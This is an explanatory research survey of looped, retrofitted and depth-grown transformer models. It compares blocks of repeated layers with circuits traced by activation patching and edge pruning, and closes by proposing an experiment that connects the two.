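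### Training one block to run many times

A looped model runs the same block several times and learns its weights under those conditions. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one with 3.5 billion parameters on about 800 billion tokens. It has only eight layers: two that read the input (the prelude P), four that repeat (the recurrent block R) and two that produce the prediction (the coda C). For an input x and r passes, it computes

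e = P(x)

s_i = R(e, s_(i−1)), for i = 1 to r

prediction = C(s_r)

The starting state s₀ is random. Every pass receives both the previous state and the encoded input e, which helps the block reach a similar result from different starting points. With 32 passes, each token goes through 2 + 4 · 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

The number of passes through the block varied randomly during training, with a mean of about 32, so the block had to produce a useful state after few passes as well as many. To save memory, Geiping and colleagues backpropagated through only the last eight passes.

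The table shows the finished model's scores in per cent. WinoGrande is a set of two-option commonsense questions.

| Passes | ARC, easier questions | MMLU | WinoGrande | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9 | 23.6 | 49.4 | 29.3 |
| 4 | 57.2 | 23.3 | 55.2 | 36.1 |
| 8 | 66.1 | 24.9 | 55.6 | 45.1 |
| 16 | 68.4 | 29.2 | 57.8 | 48.7 |
| 32 | 69.9 | 31.4 | 59.4 | 65.2 |

On GSM8K, the model solved none of the problems with one pass and 34.8% with 32 passes, or 42.1% with more lenient scoring. The large jump on HellaSwag between 16 and 32 passes is doubtful, because Geiping and colleagues also report that the model nearly reaches its peak score on that test with eight passes. The last row may use a different scoring method.

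With one pass through the block, scores are close to guessing on most of these tests because the block rarely ran just once in training. Frozen models have the opposite problem with repeated passes, since they were trained with only one.

Geiping and colleagues also trained an otherwise identical model that always used a single pass through the block. After 180 billion tokens, it scored 1.8% on GSM8K, while the looped model scored 9.0%. The comparison shows that a block can learn to use extra passes. But the looped model ran 132 layers per token and the single-pass model ran eight, so this isn't evidence that looping beats an ordinary model with equal computation.

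Training a model to loop through a block of layers doesn't guarantee that extra passes will help. In one failed run, the model learned to ignore the incoming state, and its perplexity was the same after one pass as after 32. Changing the normalisation and lowering the learning rate solved the problem.

The successful model's predictions settled after different numbers of passes on different tasks. On the harder ARC questions, accuracy levelled off after 8–12 passes without worked examples and after about 32 passes with 25 to 50 examples. When Geiping and colleagues stopped processing each token once another pass barely changed the prediction, school mathematics needed fewer passes than questions about moral scenarios. The number of passes therefore doesn't simply measure how much reasoning a task requires.

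Designers set the exact borders of a recurrent block, but the block can contain a sequence of stages rather than a single reasoning operation. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that these stages tend to resemble those of an ordinary transformer. In models that did not settle into a stable state, the block's function could also change from one pass to the next.

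### Adding a loop to a trained model

Training a looped model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so other researchers convert existing models. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) gradually increased the number of passes through the looped layers during further training. For the same amount of compute, the converted models did better on mathematics than the original models given ordinary further training.

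*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) converts an existing model by dividing its layers into a prelude, a recurrent block and a coda. It then trains the model on the prediction it makes after a randomly chosen number of passes through the recurrent block. A second term in the loss penalises predictions that differ too much from the original model's. *Retrofitting Recurrent Vision-Language Models from Pretrained Backbones* (2026) adapts this method to models that process images and text, and first prunes some of their layers. If the three parts have p, b and c layers and the recurrent block runs r times, the model stores p + b + c layers but runs p + rb + c.

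Repeating a block is difficult because its output has to serve as its next input. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) treats matching the output vectors to the input vectors as a central problem. *UpLoop* (2026) reduces the mismatch by repeating layers individually, arguing that this better preserves the original order of the stack. It credits the idea to *Loop the Loopies!* (2026). If pretrained models contained indivisible blocks, we would expect repeating whole blocks to suit them better. *UpLoop*'s preference for single layers suggests the opposite, although it is a design argument rather than a test of that prediction.

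Successfully converting an ordinary model into a looped one shows that training can make a stretch of its layers repeatable. The training changes the layers' weights, so the result doesn't show that they formed a block beforehand. Measuring how much training this takes would be more informative, particularly if some stretches adapted much faster than others of the same length.

### Copying layers and letting the copies diverge

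Copying layers is a looser form of repetition, because each copy has its own weights and can change with further training. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, copied layers to turn the 32-layer Mistral 7B into a 48-layer model, a method they call depth up-scaling. They removed the last eight layers from one copy of the model and the first eight from another, then joined the two. Counting from 0, the new model runs layers 0–23 and then layers 8–31. Before further training, this is the same as repeating layers 8–23 once, as Ng did with a shorter block.

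Joining two complete copies would have sent the output of layer 31 into layer 0, which normally receives raw embeddings. With the trimming, the output of layer 23 goes into layer 8, a smaller mismatch. The combined model still performed worse than the original at first, so Kim and colleagues continued pretraining it. It recovered quickly, and they think the smaller mismatch explains why.

The resulting base model averaged 66.0% on six benchmarks, compared with 61.0% for Mistral 7B. Some of that gain may come from the extra training rather than the added layers. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) includes the control needed to separate the two, a base model trained further without new layers. It also describes LLaMA PRO, which inserts copied layers that initially output zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes them.

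Depth growing copies layers repeatedly during the original training. *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (2024) introduced a version called MIDAS and reported that it improved reasoning as well as saving compute. The model starts with one small block. At each stage, MIDAS copies the middle block, inserts the copy next to it and continues training. A later variant, LIDAS, copies the layers around the exact middle of the stack. In a model with layers 0–7 and blocks of four, the two methods give these orders:

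MIDAS: 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7

LIDAS: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7

Each stage therefore begins with a repeated block, and training then adapts the model to that arrangement. In *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026), the larger models grew from four layers to 24 in six stages, with more training steps at each successive depth. Growing took about 77% of the compute of ordinary training, because the shallower models in the early stages needed less compute per step.

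Kapl and colleagues compared grown, looped and ordinary models trained on the same data. The "reasoning primitives" are short artificial tasks, such as continuing a copied list of words or finding c after reading a=3, b=8, c=a. Guessing scores 16% on average.

| Model | Separate layers | Layer passes | Facts from memory | Mathematics word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
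| Ordinary | 24 | 24 | 18.6 | 13.6 | 34.6 |
| Grown with LIDAS | 24 | 24 | 19.1 | 18.2 | 48.0 |
| Ordinary | 12 | 12 | 17.3 | 5.4 | 35.4 |
| All 12 layers run twice | 12 | 24 | 15.3 | 3.3 | 41.2 |
| Middle four layers run four times | 12 | 24 | 17.0 | 6.9 | 39.9 |

Growing the model with LIDAS raised both reasoning scores without reducing factual recall. Looping, which ran all 12 layers twice, raised the score on the primitives but lowered it on word problems. The primitives are a limited measure of reasoning, since the ordinary 12-layer model did slightly better on them than the ordinary 24-layer one.

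Growth doesn't always help, either. A smaller model with 360 million parameters scored 28.4% on the primitives when trained with MIDAS, compared with 30.0% with ordinary training. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) also found that looping favours reasoning, but describes why as an open question.

### Grown and ordinary models under the same tests

Looped and grown models show that training can produce repeatable blocks, and that these can help with some reasoning tasks. But these models are trained with repetition that ordinary training lacks, so they aren't evidence that ordinary models contain such blocks. Testing both kinds in the same way is more informative.

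An earlier paper from the same team, *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, swapped neighbouring groups of one, two, four or eight layers in the 24-layer models. Swapping single layers did little harm to either the ordinary or the MIDAS model, except near the input. With larger groups, the ordinary model's accuracy fell quickly, while the MIDAS model lost relatively little from swaps of up to four layers. Swapping eight-layer groups in the middle reduced the ordinary model to chance, but the MIDAS model stayed above it.

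The grown blocks resemble repeated steps of one procedure more than a chain of specialised modules. Swapping them doesn't ruin the result, as it should if each had a different job, probably because they began as copies and still do similar work.

The order of layers within a block matters. Reversing four consecutive layers harmed the grown model much more than swapping pairs of layers did, and the damage was always substantial when the reversed layers crossed the border between two blocks. This match between the damage and the known borders is good evidence that growth leaves a lasting structure. However, a reversal across a border disturbs two blocks instead of one, which may be enough to explain the greater damage.

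The layers of a grown block also have recurring roles. Attention contributes least in a block's first layer and most in its last, and this pattern repeats in each block. Skipping the second layer of a block has an especially strong effect on the third. But the third layer also depends directly on almost every earlier layer, including those outside its block, so even blocks that training deliberately encouraged are not self-contained.

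Kapl and colleagues found the same repeating four-layer pattern in looped models, but no clear repeating structure in the ordinary model. The earlier paper also found almost no similarity between the weights of different parts of the ordinary model. This is weaker evidence, because two layers could perform the same function with their neurons in a different order. The lack of a repeating pattern is stronger evidence, but this test can only find structures that recur, so it would miss a reasoning block that occurred once in the stack.

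The most relevant experiment repeated four middle layers without any further training. Accuracy on a task of copying real words rose by up to a factor of two in the models grown with MIDAS and LIDAS, while the ordinary model rarely improved. One extra pass gave most of the gain, two usually gave the highest score, and further passes often lowered it. All the models chose from given answers, so a change in answer format can't explain the difference.

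The models had the same final design and training data, so this result suggests that the benefit depends on the repetition built into training. The comparison is narrow, though. The largest gain is the best result on one of several artificial tasks, and the effect was weaker on some of the others. Guessing gives 10% on the copying task, so doubling a low score may take fewer extra correct answers than "doubling" suggests. Larger ordinary models might also respond differently.

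The experiment also doesn't show whether the exact borders between blocks matter. If the layers follow a pattern that repeats every four layers, repeating any four consecutive layers preserves it. For example, repeating layers 10–13 crosses a border between blocks but keeps every kind of layer in its usual order. Repeating three or five layers would break the pattern. Kapl and colleagues focused on blocks of four, so they didn't test whether a repeated run must be four layers long.

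They then trained the models to repeat one block a second time during the last 15% of pretraining, using text with more mathematics. The table compares the results with the same final training without repetition, in per cent:

| Model | Block run twice | Mathematics word problems | Reasoning primitives | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 33.0 | 39.2 | 10.6 |
| Ordinary | 8–11 | 34.8 | 40.9 | 12.6 |
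| Ordinary | 12–15 | 34.0 | 39.8 | 11.8 |
| Grown with LIDAS | None | 35.5 | 52.6 | 13.3 |
| Grown with LIDAS | 8–11 | 38.8 | 54.8 | 17.4 |
| Grown with LIDAS | 12–15 | 38.1 | 56.6 | 15.5 |

Repeating layers 8–11 worked best overall for both models, although the grown model did better on the primitives when it repeated layers 12–15. On GSM8K, repeating layers 8–11 raised the grown model's score by 4.0 points, or about 2.9 standard errors if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. The ordinary model gained 2.0 points, or about 1.6 standard errors. After this training, extra passes also did less harm to the ordinary model's performance. Three additional passes had previously made it worse, but now they sometimes improved it slightly.

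Growth can't explain why repeating layers 8–11 generally works best in both models, because the ordinary model never had copied blocks. These layers could form a natural block, or they could be part of a broader middle region that adapts easily to repetition. Repeating layers 12–15 also raised every score, which fits a broader region, but in four of the six comparisons the gain was only about 40–60% of the gain from layers 8–11. On GSM8K, the two positions differed by only 1.3 standard errors in the grown model and less in the ordinary one. Kapl and colleagues tested only the six blocks that start at multiples of four, so their results can't show whether there is a sharp border.

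## How do blocks of layers compare with circuits traced inside a model?

Ng, xlayn and Panuganti use the word "circuit" for a run of adjacent layers, while interpretability researchers use it for a set of connected components that may lie in any layers. Panuganti acknowledges the difference. He looks for blocks of layers without trying to find out what individual neurons or features compute, which avoids the work of tracing. A traced reasoning circuit could still fit both meanings if all its parts lay in a few adjacent layers.

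### How researchers trace a circuit

To trace a circuit, researchers choose a narrow behaviour and write pairs of prompts that differ in one detail that changes the answer. *A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) used logic puzzles. In one, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and the facts are that A and D are true and B is false. The model's proof should begin with A, the fact that makes C true, if the question is about C, and with D if the question is about E.

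They ran the model on both prompts and recorded each component's output. Then they ran it on the first prompt again, but replaced one head's output with its output from the second. If this moves the model's preference from A towards D, the answer depends on information the head carries. This is called activation patching. A related technique, path patching, tests a connection between two heads. Researchers change the first head's output, record how the second head's output changes, and feed only that change into an otherwise normal run.

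The components and connections with the largest effects make up a candidate circuit, which should pass two tests. If the model needs the circuit, replacing the circuit's activity with activity from the second prompt should change the answer. Self-repair can hide this when researchers replace parts one at a time. If the circuit suffices, the model should still answer correctly when everything outside the circuit has its activity from the second prompt. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, measure this by

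f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. N is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit working normally, and ∅ is the model with every component's activity replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's whole preference for the right answer, and 0 means that it reproduces none of it.

A traced circuit therefore could not run by itself as a small model. The other components still run, but with information from the wrong prompt. The choice of prompts also partly determines what researchers find, because anything the two prompts have in common stays in place. In the logic puzzles, the rules and facts come before the question, so whatever the model works out about them before reaching the question is the same in both runs and doesn't have to be part of the circuit.

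### A logic circuit in Gemma-2-9B

Hong and colleagues traced how Mistral-7B and two Gemma models choose the first letter of a proof. To do this, a model must find the right rule, find the relevant facts and decide between them. On puzzles with "or", Gemma-2-9B wrote a correct proof about 83% of the time and Mistral-7B about 70%.

The circuit found in Gemma-2-9B has 13 attention heads in four groups. The last column, calculated from the paper's results, gives f when the group in that row does not work normally and the other three do.

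| Group | Heads | Layers | What the heads do | f without the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 4 | 19, 21, 22, 23 | Find the rule that the question is about | 0.02 |
| Rule-moving | 3 | 20, 23, 24 | Carry this information to the position just before the answer | 0.30 |
| Fact-processing | 4 | 24, 25, 26 | Attend to the relevant fact | 0.59 |
| Decision | 2 | 28, 30 | Select the letter to write | −0.06 |

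The groups act roughly in this order. The rule-locating head in layer 19 puts over 85% of its attention on the conclusion of the right rule, and the decision head in layer 30 puts about 80% on the right letter. Hong and colleagues checked the first group by swapping the positions of the two rules, which leaves the answer unchanged but should disrupt a head that locates rules. Rule-locating heads showed the strongest effects, but so did a head in layer 17 that is not among the circuit's 13 heads, so the circuit's boundary is slightly uncertain.

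When all the attention heads carried activity from the second prompt, the model preferred the wrong answer as strongly as it normally prefers the right one. With the 13 heads working normally, it recovered 94% of its usual preference for the right answer, so f = (0.94 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.97. Without the rule-locating or decision heads, the circuit recovers almost nothing, but without the fact-processing heads it still recovers more than half. Hong and colleagues nonetheless conclude that every group is critical.

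This is close to what Ng claimed for his blocks, since the circuit largely fails when certain parts are missing. But the circuit contains only 13 of the model's 672 heads, spread over 12 layers. No run of five adjacent layers contains a head from every group, because the last rule-locating head is in layer 23 and the first decision head is in layer 28. A block of the size Panuganti describes therefore could not hold the whole procedure.

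The 13 heads aren't the whole mechanism either. The researchers replaced the activity of the other attention heads, but let the feed-forward sublayers run normally on whatever input they received. Patching these sublayers directly had little effect, except in the first layer, where the sublayer seems to act as part of the embedding.

Mistral-7B had the same four groups. Both it and Gemma-2-9B reused their rule-locating and decision heads when they needed a rule later in the proof, so a component can serve more than one step even within one task. In the larger Gemma-2-27B, some fact-processing heads affected the answer without going through the decision heads, and other heads attended to the words "and" and "or". This model also had to solve a wider set of puzzles, which may explain the extra heads. Three-layer transformers trained only on the puzzles separated the steps less clearly but were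 still nearly perfectly accurate, so the task evidently doesn't require separate parts for each step.

### How sparse and reliable are traced circuits?

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, automated the search for a circuit's connections. They give each connection from component j to component i a weight z_ji between 0 and 1, and replace the input to component i with

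Σ_j [z_ji · y_j + (1 − z_ji) · ỹ_j]

where y_j is component j's output on the original prompt and ỹ_j its output on the altered one. Training pushes most weights to 0 while keeping the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones. The connections whose weights end up near 1 form the circuit.

They applied this to CodeLlama-13B, which had to evaluate expressions built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not". The full model has 3,872,820 connections. When the prompt gave written instructions, a circuit of 1,041 connections (0.027%) scored 79.3%, and the full model scored 82.0%. When the prompt gave three worked examples instead, a circuit of 1,464 connections (0.038%) scored 87.3%, and the full model scored 89.3%.

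These two circuits share 653 connections, while two random selections of the same sizes would share less than one on average. Using only the shared connections, the model scored 72.5% with instructions and 68.3% with examples, on a task where guessing gives about 50%. So the model relies on many of the same connections for both prompts, but neither circuit contains the other.

A circuit can be about as accurate as the full model without doing the same computation. The circuit for written instructions gave the same answer as the full model only 90% of the time. Bhaskar and colleagues also warn that a circuit can reproduce a model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model produces them.

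Mueller and colleagues compared many methods of tracing circuits on four kinds of task: naming the right person in a sentence, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and the ARC science questions. For each method, they averaged the distance between f and its ideal value of 1 over circuits of different sizes. A perfect method would score 0, and random selections of connections scored about 0.7. The best method overall, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients, scored 0.00 on names and arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.14 on simple multiple choice, 0.11 on the easier ARC questions and 0.22 on the harder ones. These scores are far better than chance, but they are worse on tasks that resemble ordinary benchmarks.

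They are also a weak test of very sparse circuits. The average weights equal ranges of circuit size equally, so circuits with up to 1% of the connections account for only about 1% of it. A method could score close to 0 even if its circuits failed at the sizes that Bhaskar and colleagues reported.

Mueller and colleagues knew the correct circuit in only one case, a small model that they had trained to contain it. They measured how often each method ranked a real connection above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best method on this test scored 0.81, while the method that did best overall scored 0.71. Patching each connection separately, which is slower but exact, scored only 0.28. They suggest two possible reasons: they gave exact patching fewer examples, and the separate effects of connections may not predict what happens when several change together. Pruning methods that rank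 single layers also have this second problem.

The size of a traced circuit also depends on the method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that one method needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections as another to reproduce a behaviour about equally well. However, a core of heads recurred across circuits, and heads that copy earlier text were especially common in it. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with the standard copying pattern belonged to the core. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes circuits of 107 and 111 heads in two models, much larger than the logic circuit. The boundaries of traced circuits can thus be as debatable as those of repeated blocks, but researchers can test what each part of a circuit contributes.

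### Circuits for reasoning in several steps

The circuits above produce a single answer or the first word of one. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, studied models that write out a whole deduction in a fixed symbolic format. They looked for tokens in correct deductions that the models gave a probability below 0.8. Most of these tokens specify a premise, indicate whether another premise will be added, or specify a rule. For each of these three kinds of token, they ran the model on an altered prompt, restored one head's output from the original prompt, and measured how far the right token's probability recovered.

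In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the main heads for reading rules and facts were in layers 10–12. The information then reached heads in layer 19 that matched the conditions of rules with known facts, heads in layers 17 and 28 that chose rules, and heads in layers 18 and 30 that chose premises. Three of the reading heads each handled facts, rules and the conditions of rules, and one head in layer 17 took part in several kinds of choice.

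Nguyen and colleagues then set the outputs of the most important heads, about 3% of the total, to zero. The share of correct reasoning steps fell almost to zero in all four models they tested, while removing the same number of random heads did much less damage. The models kept the format of a deduction but seemed to guess the final answer. The heads aren't specific to deduction. The paper's introduction describes the effect on MMLU as slight, but its results section reports a much larger drop than random removal caused. Setting outputs to zero also removes any constant part that later layers rely on, and the test shows only that these heads are necessary, not that they are sufficient.

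*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) traced the circuit for a simpler task, deciding whether one number is larger than another. In Qwen2.5-3B, an attention head in layer 20 passes information to two heads in layer 24. One of these mainly drives a neuron in layer 30 that favours "Yes", and the other mainly drives a neuron in layer 31 that favours "No". Other Qwen models had a similar arrangement. In models from the Llama and Gemma families, the information appeared earlier and was spread over more components.

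This path counts against an explanation Panuganti offers for reasoning blocks. He speculates that training places related computations in adjacent layers because unrelated layers between them would interfere. But in Qwen2.5-3B, three layers separate the first two steps, and at least five more separate the second step from the neurons. None of these layers has a reported role in the path.

Circuit tracing with attribution graphs works at the level of features. Researchers replace the model's feed-forward sublayers with a substitute in which only a few features are active at a time, then draw a graph of how these features contribute to the next token (*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, 2026). In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model sort the features into groups. On a task about capitals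 that requires an intermediate fact, it found a group for that fact in 97 of 100 prompts. This suggests that the traced model represents the intermediate fact, but it doesn't show that the features involved lie in adjacent layers.

### Two uses of the word "circuit"

| | Traced circuit | Repeated block |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers find it | They replace activity and keep the parts that change the answer | They repeat runs of layers and keep the run with the best score |
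| What it contains | Selected heads, neurons or connections | Every head and feed-forward sublayer in a few layers |
| Where it lies | Any layers, with gaps allowed | Adjacent layers only, because of how the search works |
| Relation to other circuits | Can share parts with them | Contains parts of every circuit that passes through its layers |
| What success shows | The model uses these parts for the behaviour | An extra pass through these layers raises the score |

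The last row matters most. A component may be essential even if running it twice doesn't help. For example, if a decision head has already selected the right letter, running it again may only make the model more confident in that letter. Repeating a component might also help when the model can do the task without it. So even a real gain from repetition isn't enough to identify a traced circuit.

### How overlapping circuits could look like one block

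Suppose, with invented numbers, that circuit A has components in layers 2, 7, 8 and 9, and circuit B has components in layers 6, 7, 8 and 13. Repeating layer 7 or layer 8 raises the score on both circuits' tasks by 2 points. Repeating layer 9 lowers the score on circuit A's task by 5 points, because it doubles a signal that the circuit should add only once. Repeating layer 6 lowers the score on circuit B's task by 5 points for the same reason. Repeating any other layer has no effect, and the effects of repeating several layers add up.

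| Layers repeated | Task A | Task B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | +2 | +2 | +4 |
| 8 | +2 | +2 | +4 |
| 7–8 | +4 | +4 | +8 |
| 6–7 | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| 8–9 | −3 | +2 | −1 |
| 6–8 | +4 | −1 | +3 |
| 7–9 | −1 | +4 | +3 |

The total peaks sharply at layers 7–8, and moving the block by one layer in either direction turns a gain of 8 into a loss of 1. Two longer, overlapping circuits produce this peak. Circuit A runs from layer 2 to layer 9 and sets the upper border, while circuit B runs from layer 6 to layer 13 and sets the lower one. Together they produce a pattern that looks like a two-layer reasoning circuit with exact borders.

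Scoring the tasks separately would reveal this. On task A alone, repeating layers 3–8 gains as much as repeating layers 7–8, so the lower border disappears, and on task B alone the upper border disappears. Ng chose his first block as the best compromise between two probes, and that kind of selection could combine borders in this way.

This kind of overlap is likely in real models. Han and colleagues found separate sets of neurons for several kinds of reasoning in the same mid-to-late layers. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) reports that in the reasoning model R1-Llama-8B, the heads that attend most strongly from the final answer back to the written reasoning are mainly in layers 8–16. That range includes layers 10–12, where Nguyen and colleagues found their reading heads in a related model. Attention alone doesn't prove that a head affects the answer, but a block in this region would probably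 contain parts of several mechanisms.

Researchers have traced a logical reasoning circuit in Mistral-7B and also scanned the model for repeatable blocks, which allows a rough comparison. The circuit lies in layers 9–19 of the base model. Panuganti's best block in the instruction-tuned version was layers 2–4, below the circuit. His second-best block, layers 17–19, overlaps the circuit's upper end. Repeating layers 17–19 gave 10 correct answers out of 17, compared with 12 for layers 2–4, a difference that could easily be chance. The tracing and the scan also used different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show whether repetition acts on the traced circuit.

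### An experiment to connect them

A direct test would trace a circuit and repeat a block in the same model on the same task. Gemma-2-9B and the logic puzzles are a good starting point. Researchers would first use one set of puzzles to search for a block that improves the proofs when repeated, then confirm the gain on another set. They might find no such block, since gains in frozen models are often small.

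If they did find one, they would check which of the 13 heads lie inside it. Layers 22–26, for example, contain eight of them, along with 72 other heads and five feed-forward sublayers. They would then run the block normally and change only the second pass. In one version, each layer would add only the output of its circuit heads:

x(l+1) = x(l) + Σ a_i(x(l))

where the sum runs over the circuit's heads in layer l, and a_i is the output of head i. In another version, the second pass would use everything in the block except these heads. The possible explanations for a gain predict different results:

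| Second pass | The traced circuit causes the gain | The block works only as a whole | Any extra refinement helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole block | Full gain | Full gain | Full gain |
| Circuit heads only | Most of the gain | Little or no gain | Part of the gain |
| Rest of the block | Little or no gain | Little or no gain | Part of the gain |
| Random heads from the same layers | Little or no gain | Little or no gain | About the same as circuit heads |

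The random heads' combined output should be as large as that of the circuit heads. Otherwise, one set might score better only because repeating it disturbs the model less. A further version should repeat the feed-forward sublayers along with the circuit heads, because the heads might need them to make use of a second pass. Repeating the circuit heads outside the block would also be a useful test. If this improved the score just as much, the block's borders would have little to do with the circuit.

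Researchers can avoid small tests by generating as many puzzles as they need. With 4,000 new puzzles and an accuracy of about 80%, the difference in accuracy between two versions would have a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points if we treat their answers as independent.

A brief search of preprints and the wider web found no work that repeats only the components of a traced circuit. The closest result was Panuganti's work, which repeats whole layers.
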